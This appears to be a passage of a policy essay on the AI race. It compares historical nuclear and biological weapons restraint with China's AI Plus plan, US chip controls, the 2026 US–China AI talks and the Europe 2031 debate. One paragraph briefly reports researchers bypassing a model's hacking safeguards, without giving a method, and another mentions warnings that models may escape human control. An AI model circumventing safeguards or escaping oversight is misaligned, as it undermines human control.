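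The effect on treaties is better documented. Sweden proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1957. In 1962 it joined a new committee of eighteen nations in Geneva, which the United Nations had created to get the United States and the Soviet Union negotiating. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish work there, later shared the Nobel Peace Prize, and Jonter credits Sweden with a large contribution. Treaties were also expected to influence whether countries stood back. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries*, written before France had the bomb, predicted that a disarmament agreement between the existing nuclear powers would put strong pressure on other countries not to build weapons. It predicted that this pressure would fade unless effective controls followed fairly quickly.

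Sweden's promise also needed proof, since its government had once hidden weapons research behind a defensive label. *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* (Jonter, 2002), written more than thirty years after the programme ended, draws on the energy company's archives and interviews with people who had taken part. Its main purpose was to show the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, that all the work had stopped. Doubts can return even after such a review. *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program* (Allen, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the head of the Swedish armed forces had to deny rumours of a revival. He said there was no plan to restart the programme "right now".

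### The United States renounced biological weapons and the Soviet Union did not

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and limited further research to defence. A government review had found that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. The United States kept its nuclear arsenal but destroyed its biological stocks between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign journalists watched.

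The renunciation made a treaty easier to reach, because American negotiators no longer had a programme to protect. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons altogether. But the convention had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet government violated it from the start. The renunciation's effect on countries that might have started their own programmes is hard to isolate, since the treaty soon put pressure on them too.

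Soviet scientists had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to build a much larger programme, using genetic engineering, between 1969 and 1971. The programme became the biggest in the world and ran for about twenty years. Its scientists prepared smallpox, plague and Marburg virus for use as weapons.

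Zilinskas traces the decision mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to bring Soviet biology up to Western standards after the state had suppressed genetics for decades. According to several former colleagues, he had little personal interest in weapons but knew that leaders would pay for them. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum on the need to develop biological weapons with the new techniques.

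General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, faced some defence officials who thought that biological weapons were ineffective and that a country with a growing nuclear arsenal did not need them. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and moved the work into companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, so the doubters would have struggled to prove him wrong.

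### Did Soviet leaders disbelieve Nixon or take advantage of him?

One reading of this history, supported by good evidence, is that unilateral restraint fails because a rival will take advantage of it. A weapon that no other country knew about or could defend against promised a military advantage. Senior Soviet intelligence officials had access to raw reports, and Zilinskas judged that they must have known the American programme had ended. The Soviet programme was also useless as a public deterrent, because the government denied having it. Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that the Soviet Union would cooperate with the West for a while, continue its "massive military programs" and return to a more aggressive policy in the 1980s.

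The other reading is that the Soviet side did not believe a promise it could not check. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg interviewed had heard at secret-police briefings that American work was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons buildings that were due to become cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the tour was superficial. Even a thorough tour could only have shown that weapons work no longer took place in those buildings.

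The American government gave the Soviets a further reason for suspicion in the late 1960s, when its intelligence services ran a deception campaign implying that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general who secretly worked for the Americans, and false reports continued after Nixon's announcement. Garthoff asks in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever". According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that Soviet officials appear at least to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was making one.

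Petrovsky's visit came after the decision to expand, so it cannot have caused that decision. Many former weapons scientists also thought that the intended target was China, and no American promise could have removed that motive. Disbelief probably explains the scale of the programme, and why Smirnov overcame the doubters, better than it explains why Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted the programme. The question remains open because the Russian archives are closed and Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not establish the programme's purpose definitively.

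The Soviet Union probably would not have held back even if Nixon had kept the American biological programme. The United States retained chemical weapons, and a senior Soviet planner, Andrian Danilevich, later recalled that his country matched every American means of delivering them, even though it considered them of secondary importance. A continuing American biological programme would have given Smirnov a true argument instead of a false one. Renunciation did not stop a determined rival, but the case does not show that it caused the rival's expansion.

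Each side would have needed a way to verify what the other was doing. American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s was poor, and outsiders learned little about its scale until a leading scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents that show Soviet leaders debating how to maintain the cover-up as the United States and Britain protested. In September 1992 Russia promised the two countries access to its military biological institutes, then failed to provide it.

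American openness also had a drawback. In the 1970s the United States declassified many documents from its old programme, and a Soviet germ bomblet closely resembled a design in them. In 2001 the government moved to reclassify many of the documents, but it could not recall copies that had circulated for more than 35 years.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Like biological weapons, AI is harder to observe than nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was able to run much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, because the same equipment and skills could produce medicines. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so rival governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Training a frontier model requires large data centres, so a promise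 not to train one is easier to check than a promise not to grow anthrax. But a promise to use AI only for civilian purposes is much harder to check, which also affects how American officials interpret Chinese plans to concentrate on applications.

Because AI is sold commercially, the Canadian case is more relevant than the Swedish one. Cheap American uranium helped end Sweden's weapons programme, and cheap access to American models could similarly persuade a government to abandon a national frontier model. But Sweden's fuel purchases had little effect on how many warheads the United States could afford, whereas a large AI customer can strengthen a country in the race, as Canada did by supplying uranium.

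Governments also controlled the earlier programmes. Nixon could close American weapons laboratories by order, and Erlander's government controlled the company that built Sweden's reactors. A middle power that cancels a national AI project has no such control over its engineers. If it publishes the project's models and methods, as the United States did with its old weapons papers, it cannot get them back from anyone who has copied them.

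Sweden's promise not to build a bomb mattered because Sweden could have built one, whereas most middle powers could not build a frontier model. They may still have some influence on treaties. Non-proliferation is an imperfect model for an AI agreement, though, because an agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to bind the leading powers as well, as MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues. Sweden also had time to wait. It kept its nuclear option open for twelve years after Erlander's first postponement, and a bomb built in 1968 would still have been a usable weapon. An AI project that paused for even two years would be far behind the frontier, so a government can keep the option of building a frontier model only by continuing to develop one.

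## China: does an emphasis on applications calm the United States?

China's government talks more about using AI than about building the world's most capable model. This emphasis should be more likely to slow the race than any other country's, because China is the only country besides the United States with companies within months of the frontier. American officials would have less reason to hurry if they believed that China was not trying to win, but few of them seem to believe it. The US government has competed harder since the start of 2025, partly because Chinese companies kept gaining on American ones even as their government emphasized using AI in factories and hospitals.

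### The AI Plus plan

Premier Li Qiang introduced the slogan "AI Plus" in March 2024. On August 26, 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council did not define adoption precisely, so officials could easily claim to have met these targets. The guidelines also call for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

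A province can meet such targets with last year's models, because a hospital that reads scans with a year-old model adds as much to the adoption rate as one that uses the newest. China's leader, Xi Jinping, encouraged this practical approach in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI work should aim at applications. Three months later he asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about waste rather than danger, but the question suggests that he did not put superintelligence above all other goals.

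But AI Plus also supports frontier development. Its guidelines call for stronger underlying models, better-coordinated compute and more open-source development. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. So China has given up much less than Sweden did when it stopped short of building a nuclear bomb. China has neither announced a national drive to build superintelligence nor promised to refrain from one.

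### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the University of Cambridge, thinks the usual American account, that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance, is mostly wrong. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, reached a similar view in October 2026. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first.

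Americans talk about a race much more openly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. President Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge and something to gain. They compare this to past cases where interested groups exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap is probably one such case, since the US Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles while seeking money for its own missiles.

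Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI could at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He doubts, however, that the Chinese state is currently pursuing such an advantage.

The best evidence against him comes from Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, among the firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has made artificial general intelligence the company's main objective and describes it as a step towards superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company was also pursuing general intelligence, and that its problem was a shortage of chips, not money. The state is helping with chips, and in May 2024 it set up its third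 national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the American leaders on Raschka's measure.

This shows that some Chinese companies are racing, but it is weaker evidence about the government. Alibaba sells cloud computing and, like Meta, has commercial reasons to announce grand goals. China would need its own chips even if it pursued only AI Plus, particularly since the United States restricted exports of the best chips in October 2022. One would expect a model three months behind the frontier both from a company that wants to overtake the leaders and from one that is content to copy them cheaply.

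Chip purchases offer a better test of the government's priorities. By late 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy from the United States was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw "a paucity of orders" for it. He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to pass up better foreign chips while its own lagged by years, so the low orders suggest that China is putting long-term self-reliance ahead of speed. However, Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres abroad, so their orders understate the compute they could use.

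Rendall and colleagues' point about technology controls has already weakened. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposed rules are mild compared with nuclear secrecy, but they show that the Chinese government has begun to treat some AI as too valuable or too dangerous to give away.

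A month later, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, addressed superintelligence. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Leaders who fear losing control of AI have a reason to hold back, but the essay also weakens the argument that China was not racing because its leaders did not take superintelligence seriously.

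On balance, China has companies that want to reach the frontier and a government that supports them mainly for the sake of growth and independence. There is no good public evidence of a state project to build superintelligence first. American officials could reasonably accept this and still worry, because the companies' work would give such a project a head start if Chinese leaders ever wanted one.

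### How the United States reacted to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on many mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for its base model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Many readers took this as the full cost and concluded that American companies were wasting billions of dollars.

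On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that they had fallen behind. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the model and said his company would bring some releases forward, which is a clear example of racing.

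Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded by defending export controls. Amadori and colleagues quote his argument that democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail" and that a temporary lead might become a durable one. They place this argument in what they call the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, AI will eventually do most AI research, so whoever reaches that point first will improve faster than everyone else and keep widening the gap. A lead of a few months could then be enough to dominate all rivals. A Chinese policy about hospitals will do little to reassure someone who believes this, because they care about how far behind Chinese companies are when AI takes over most of the research.

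American leaders already believed they were in an AI race before DeepSeek gave them a reason to think they could lose it. The Biden administration announced its plan to ration chips by country a week before R1 came out, and the commission had called for a Manhattan Project before then too. On January 23, four days before the stock market fell, Trump ordered officials to write an action plan for American dominance in AI.

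The resulting plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025 and called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had given its model away, and its influence is clearest in the plan's section on open models. That section treats open models as another area of competition, arguing that the United States needs leading ones of its own because they could become global standards. The plan also told government testers to examine Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda.

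### How applications and open weights narrow the lead

A Chinese open-weight model puts the same pressure on American developers as Halvia's hypothetical model would. It takes their paying customers and leaves them less time to profit from each new release, even if the Chinese developer doesn't want to build superintelligence.

Widespread use of AI in China can also strengthen Chinese developers. Hospitals and factories pay them, report problems, and create a steady market for Chinese chips that would otherwise struggle to compete with Nvidia's. The data centres that serve these users can often train new models too, so an American analyst cannot tell from the number of chips which use their owners intend.

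But AI Plus could also slow Chinese frontier work for a few years, until the extra revenue and chip production make up for it. China has received only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and chips that are answering patients' questions are unavailable for training frontier models. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly China can make good chips, and this is also what American officials are least willing to take risks on.

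The model by Armstrong and colleagues helps show how much reassurance China would have to offer. When capabilities are public, a runner-up that closes half the gap can cause the leader to halve its safety level. The runner-up could offset this by caring half as much about losing, but only if the leader knew. AI Plus may be a sign that China minds an American lead less than Americans assume. But Americans have no way to measure how much China minds, whereas they can measure a narrower gap with benchmarks.

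The dangers of the models themselves add to the pressure. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that a continued American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Open weights make this worse from his point of view, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once criminals have a copy. If China's new export rules kept its most capable models from being published, they would remove some of this pressure but might create a different kind, because American intelligence agencies would have to guess at the capabilities of models they can now download and test. The simplified licensing for open-source exports suggests that most Chinese models will stay public.

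Chinese open models also earn China goodwill abroad. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued in July 2026 that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. This account of American motives may be self-serving. Still, a US government that wants the world to use American AI will see each partner country as a customer it could lose, so a strategy of sharing can look aggressive.

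### Chip rules and the prophecy that fulfils itself

If American policy responded to Chinese restraint, the response would likely show in chip exports. US export policy has changed repeatedly, but the changes have had little connection to anything China held back from doing. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision in July, and in August arranged for the government to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race. That seems right, but the reason was trade, and nobody in the administration presented the sales as a reward for Chinese caution.

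The United States tightened its export controls again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. The law firm links the timing to worries about chip smuggling and the prospect of tough questions from Congress.

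Some companies from the five named countries host data centres, which American officials now see as a way for China to get compute. These countries did not decide to enter the race, but companies that host data centres can draw a country into it.

Chip controls are central to the argument that talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. American officials say that China is racing, so they restrict its access to chips. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants to hold them back, so they spend more on developing their own chips and perhaps take superintelligence more seriously. American officials then cite that spending as proof that they were right. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, its leaders may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

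Parts of this sequence have already happened. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators broadly agree that further American curbs would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and the weak orders for the H200 fit that prediction. But China's ambition predates the main American chip controls, since it adopted its goal for 2030 five years before them, in 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has written that China had its own Sputnik moment when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the world's best players at the board game Go. China has also faced pressure from American allies, including Dutch limits on chipmaking equipment.

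The last step, in which Chinese leaders start a state race to superintelligence because Americans claimed they had already started one, is still a forecast. It is reasonable because the Soviet biological programme grew partly because of false reports of American work. But the United States could not end the competition just by changing its rhetoric. Chinese companies would still want American customers, and the dominance doctrine would still worry people even if they had never heard a politician mention China.

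### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both governments had announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A laboratory losing control of a model might qualify, but so might an ordinary cyberattack, which neither government would be eager to discuss.

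The White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about AI far more capable than humans. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But in the Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi uses the ordinary Chinese phrase for artificial intelligence. Only Trump speaks of "super intelligence", which he mentions alongside farm products and energy as a field for cooperation.

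On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be the most useful part of the talks. Rendall and colleagues favour such exchanges because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Yet when Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

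The leaders met again on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would seem to let an autonomous drone choose a target in a small operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains neither version. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". By the end of the month, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

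Xi and President Joe Biden set a clearer precedent in November 2024, when they both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments published the commitment. The 2026 pledge would cover far more weapons, but so far it is known only from one official's description.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. According to Morrison Foerster, the new chip rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

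### Whether the United States has noticed Chinese restraint

Americans have noticed China's emphasis on applications. In August 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI while China was putting existing AI to use. But they meant this as advice on how to compete. On this view, China is still in the first race, and AI Plus is part of a second one, over adoption, which China might win.

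American officials show less sign of believing that China is holding back on superintelligence. Bessent told his New York audience in November to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, and in his remarks on cyberattacks he treats Chinese models as a reason to stay ahead. This disbelief is partly self-interested, since American companies gain so much from it, but it also has some basis. China's leaders have never said that they will refrain from building superintelligence, and the shortage of chips could explain most of their apparent restraint. An official who thinks China is cautious only because it lacks compute will want to keep it short of compute.

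The United States has responded by talking about accidents while continuing to compete. An incident channel could stop a frightening mistake from becoming a crisis, and shared testing methods could make both countries' models safer, but neither gives an American developer a reason to spend another month testing a model before releasing it. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back too. AI Plus cannot provide that confidence because China could meet every target in the plan while also training a frontier model. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but no such limit appears in the public accounts of the 2026 talks.

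## The European Union: join the frontier race or leave it

Unlike China, the European Union has no company within months of the frontier. Its best-known developer, Mistral of France, trains general-purpose models, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, judged that by July 2026 it had not trained one with enough compute to count as a frontier model under California law. Europeans argued for much of 2026 about what to do, but they focused mostly on Europe's own independence and wealth, and few asked how their proposals would affect the race between the United States and China. A European frontier model would probably change that race very little, while data centres built with American partners would probably help American developers. The EU's most direct influence is its law on AI developers, although there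 is little proof so far that it has changed how they behave.

### The *Europe 2031* scenario

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), published on June 11, is an 18,000-word story about a young official at the European Commission, the EU's executive, who cannot get her bosses to take AI seriously. The early chapters follow real events from January 2025 onwards, and the rest is invented. In 2029 the United States rations frontier AI by country and halves the computing capacity that most of Europe can rent from American cloud companies. In 2030 an American AI company buys failing European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories. By 2031 Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone.

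The paper traces this decline to compute. It puts Europe's current share of the world's AI compute at about 5% and the American share at about 80%, which leaves Europe little leverage if Washington restricts access.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures compute by the electricity that AI data centres can draw. It takes the AI Futures Project forecasting group's estimate of 300 gigawatts (GW) worldwide in 2030 and extends the curve to 373 GW in 2031. As a check, it also calculates what the world's most advanced chipmaking machines could produce by then. If half of that output went to AI, AI's share would come to between 390 and 430 GW, a little above the forecast.

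The data centres that companies and governments have built or announced in Europe would total 2.3 GW at the end of 2026 and about 17.5 GW in 2031. Europe's share of the world total would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just under 5%, because other regions are building quickly too. The United States would end up with about 70%, China with 15% and everyone else with 10%. Europe's share depends heavily on the world total. If the world reached only 200 GW, the same European projects would make up almost 9% of it.

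The paper's main remedy is for Europe to host 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031. American cloud companies could build much of it, provided the data centres stay under European jurisdiction and Europe gets guaranteed access to frontier models. The paper also calls for a coalition of middle powers, more support for robotics and industrial AI, and a hopeful account of what AI could do for society. Its proposed labour reform follows the Danish model, in which firms can dismiss workers fairly easily and the state pays for retraining and income support.

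None of this amounts to joining the race to build frontier models. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, told Science|Business (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*) that Europe should assume it has already lost the competition over large language models, though he still wanted some funding for experimental approaches. The scenario asks Europe to become so important a host to American AI companies that they cannot risk upsetting it.

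### Washington switches off two models

On June 12, the day after the scenario appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its new model, a step the scenario had not placed until 2029. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched off both versions for everyone.

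The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic considered this minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

Some observers suspected another motive, the government's quarrel with Anthropic. The Defense Department had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so that quarrel cannot explain everything.

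European governments had no say in the US export controls on Anthropic. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman's complaint that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission then negotiated with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own.

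Americans got the models back first. On June 26 the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the first partners, as Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that a newer version, 5.1, was already out by then, but ENISA still had no access to it.

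The episode made the scenario famous and proved part of its case, since Washington did withdraw a frontier model from allies overnight. However, in the scenario a government was rationing scarce computing power, while the actual withdrawal came from a security order that lasted less than three weeks.

It also gave little support to their main remedy. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a data centre in Portugal running Fable 5 would have had to cut off its Portuguese users too. European data centres could have helped only as a threat, if European governments had been ready to shut them down in retaliation. That might have worked, but the US government kept its order in place even while Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the models, so it was prepared to accept a fair amount of damage to American business.

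The immediate harm to Europe was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out that a comparable OpenAI model stayed available and that open-weight models were only months behind. It made an exception for cyber defence, where organisations need the best models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them.

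### The case for leaving and the case against the scenario

Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, drew the opposite lesson from the scenario. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, he urges Europe to stop pursuing frontier models and compete instead at putting AI to good use. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari given to someone who has to organise public transport in Paris, a job that cargo bikes, minibuses and small electric cars would do better. He argues that last year's models, which impressed people at the time, can still do most of what companies and governments need.

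That is probably right for translating documents or answering routine letters, but it is wrong for cyber defence. Because open-weight models trail in hacking ability, a bank with early access to the best closed model has about half a year to repair its systems before anyone can download a model that finds the same weaknesses. A bank that waits for the open model gets it no sooner than attackers do.

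Caudron also thinks the fear behind the race is misplaced. In his view, no superpower could use AI to dominate others militarily or economically without bringing down the world order it depends on. Many Europeans once reasoned similarly that Russia would not start a war that damaged its own oil trade. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made that comparison in a debate on the Tech Policy Press podcast. She was arguing against the idea that American companies' investments would protect Europe from a cut-off, but her point applies equally to Caudron's argument.

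Kaltheuner starts her own essay on the scenario with the power needed for 15% of the world's compute, which is about 55 GW on the scenario's forecast, against roughly 2 GW today. Running all year, data centres drawing that much power would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Chips are also scarce, so Europe would have to outbid other places for them, probably with tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed power. Canada, Japan and South Korea would be bidding for the same chips while supposedly bargaining in a coalition with Europe.

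Most of the capacity would run American models. Kaltheuner compares this to Europe building a factory that quickly loses value and makes someone else's cars.

She then lists the assumptions behind the bargain. AI would have to spread through the economy in years instead of decades. The leaders' advantage would have to last, although rivals have so far copied each advance within months. Frontier models would have to earn large profits for their owners and still be worth more to European users than they cost. If competing models became interchangeable, access would be cheap and Europe would have paid heavily for something it could have bought anywhere. Kaltheuner does not claim that any of these assumptions is false, but she objects that the paper describes the harm of ignoring them and leaves out the harm of acting on them if they turn out to be wrong.

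Maximilian Negele, who worked on the scenario, answered many of these points in the podcast debate that Jahangir (2026) moderated for *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, speaking only for himself. He agreed that the scenario rests on assumptions and that governments should plan for other futures. He said the scale was deliberate and compared it to the railways of the Industrial Revolution. He denied that he and his co-authors want to spend public funds or pensions on data centres, since private companies will spend the money somewhere anyway. He also argued that compute would matter even if models became interchangeable, because it would still determine how much anyone could run them.

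His last argument seems sound, though it supports a smaller programme than the one in the scenario. A country that needs computing capacity for interchangeable models can buy it from the cheapest seller, and doesn't need to attract the companies that own the frontier models.

The disagreement is sharpest over guarantees. Negele thinks data centres on European soil give Europe something to switch off if Washington switches off access. Kaltheuner notes that in the scenario, the American government cuts off access as a routine decision during a shortage, so she sees no reason to trust a promise that it wouldn't. Britain's experience in June supports her. Anthropic had worked with the British government's AI testers before releasing Fable 5, but Britain still got no exemption.

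### How each option would affect the race

Sarah Weiler, a foreign policy researcher at the University of Strathclyde, is one of the few participants who asked about the race itself. Her *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026) objects that the scenario assumes either that European data centres will not speed up AI development or that faster development is a risk not worth resisting. She thinks the scenario repeats Anthropic's mistake of assuming that a race is inevitable and that the best response is to finish near the top.

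One reader replied to Weiler that Europe cannot do anything about the concentration of power in AI until it has some power of its own. The scenario *Europe 2031* takes a similar view on its website, which says that advanced AI could go badly wrong, in the worst case causing human extinction, and that a stronger Europe would make this less likely. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on Europe using its new influence to ask for caution, and a government that has spent years attracting American data centres may prefer to ask for cheaper access to AI.

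The paper answers the concern about speed by arguing that chipmakers are already producing as much as they can, so a chip installed in Norway would otherwise have gone to Virginia or Abu Dhabi. By its figures, reaching 15% would take about 9 percentage points from the American share and 1.5 from the Chinese share, and the world total would stay the same.

That argument is good for the next year or two but weaker for 2031. The extra European demand would come to nearly 40 GW, and orders on that scale, placed years ahead, would encourage chipmakers to expand. By the paper's own calculation, the most advanced chipmaking machines could supply up to 57 GW more than it forecasts. Electricity is also a constraint. Negele mentioned that American cloud companies are already building their own gas plants to power data centres. A company that has chips but is waiting for electricity can start sooner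 at a site with a ready connection to the European grid.

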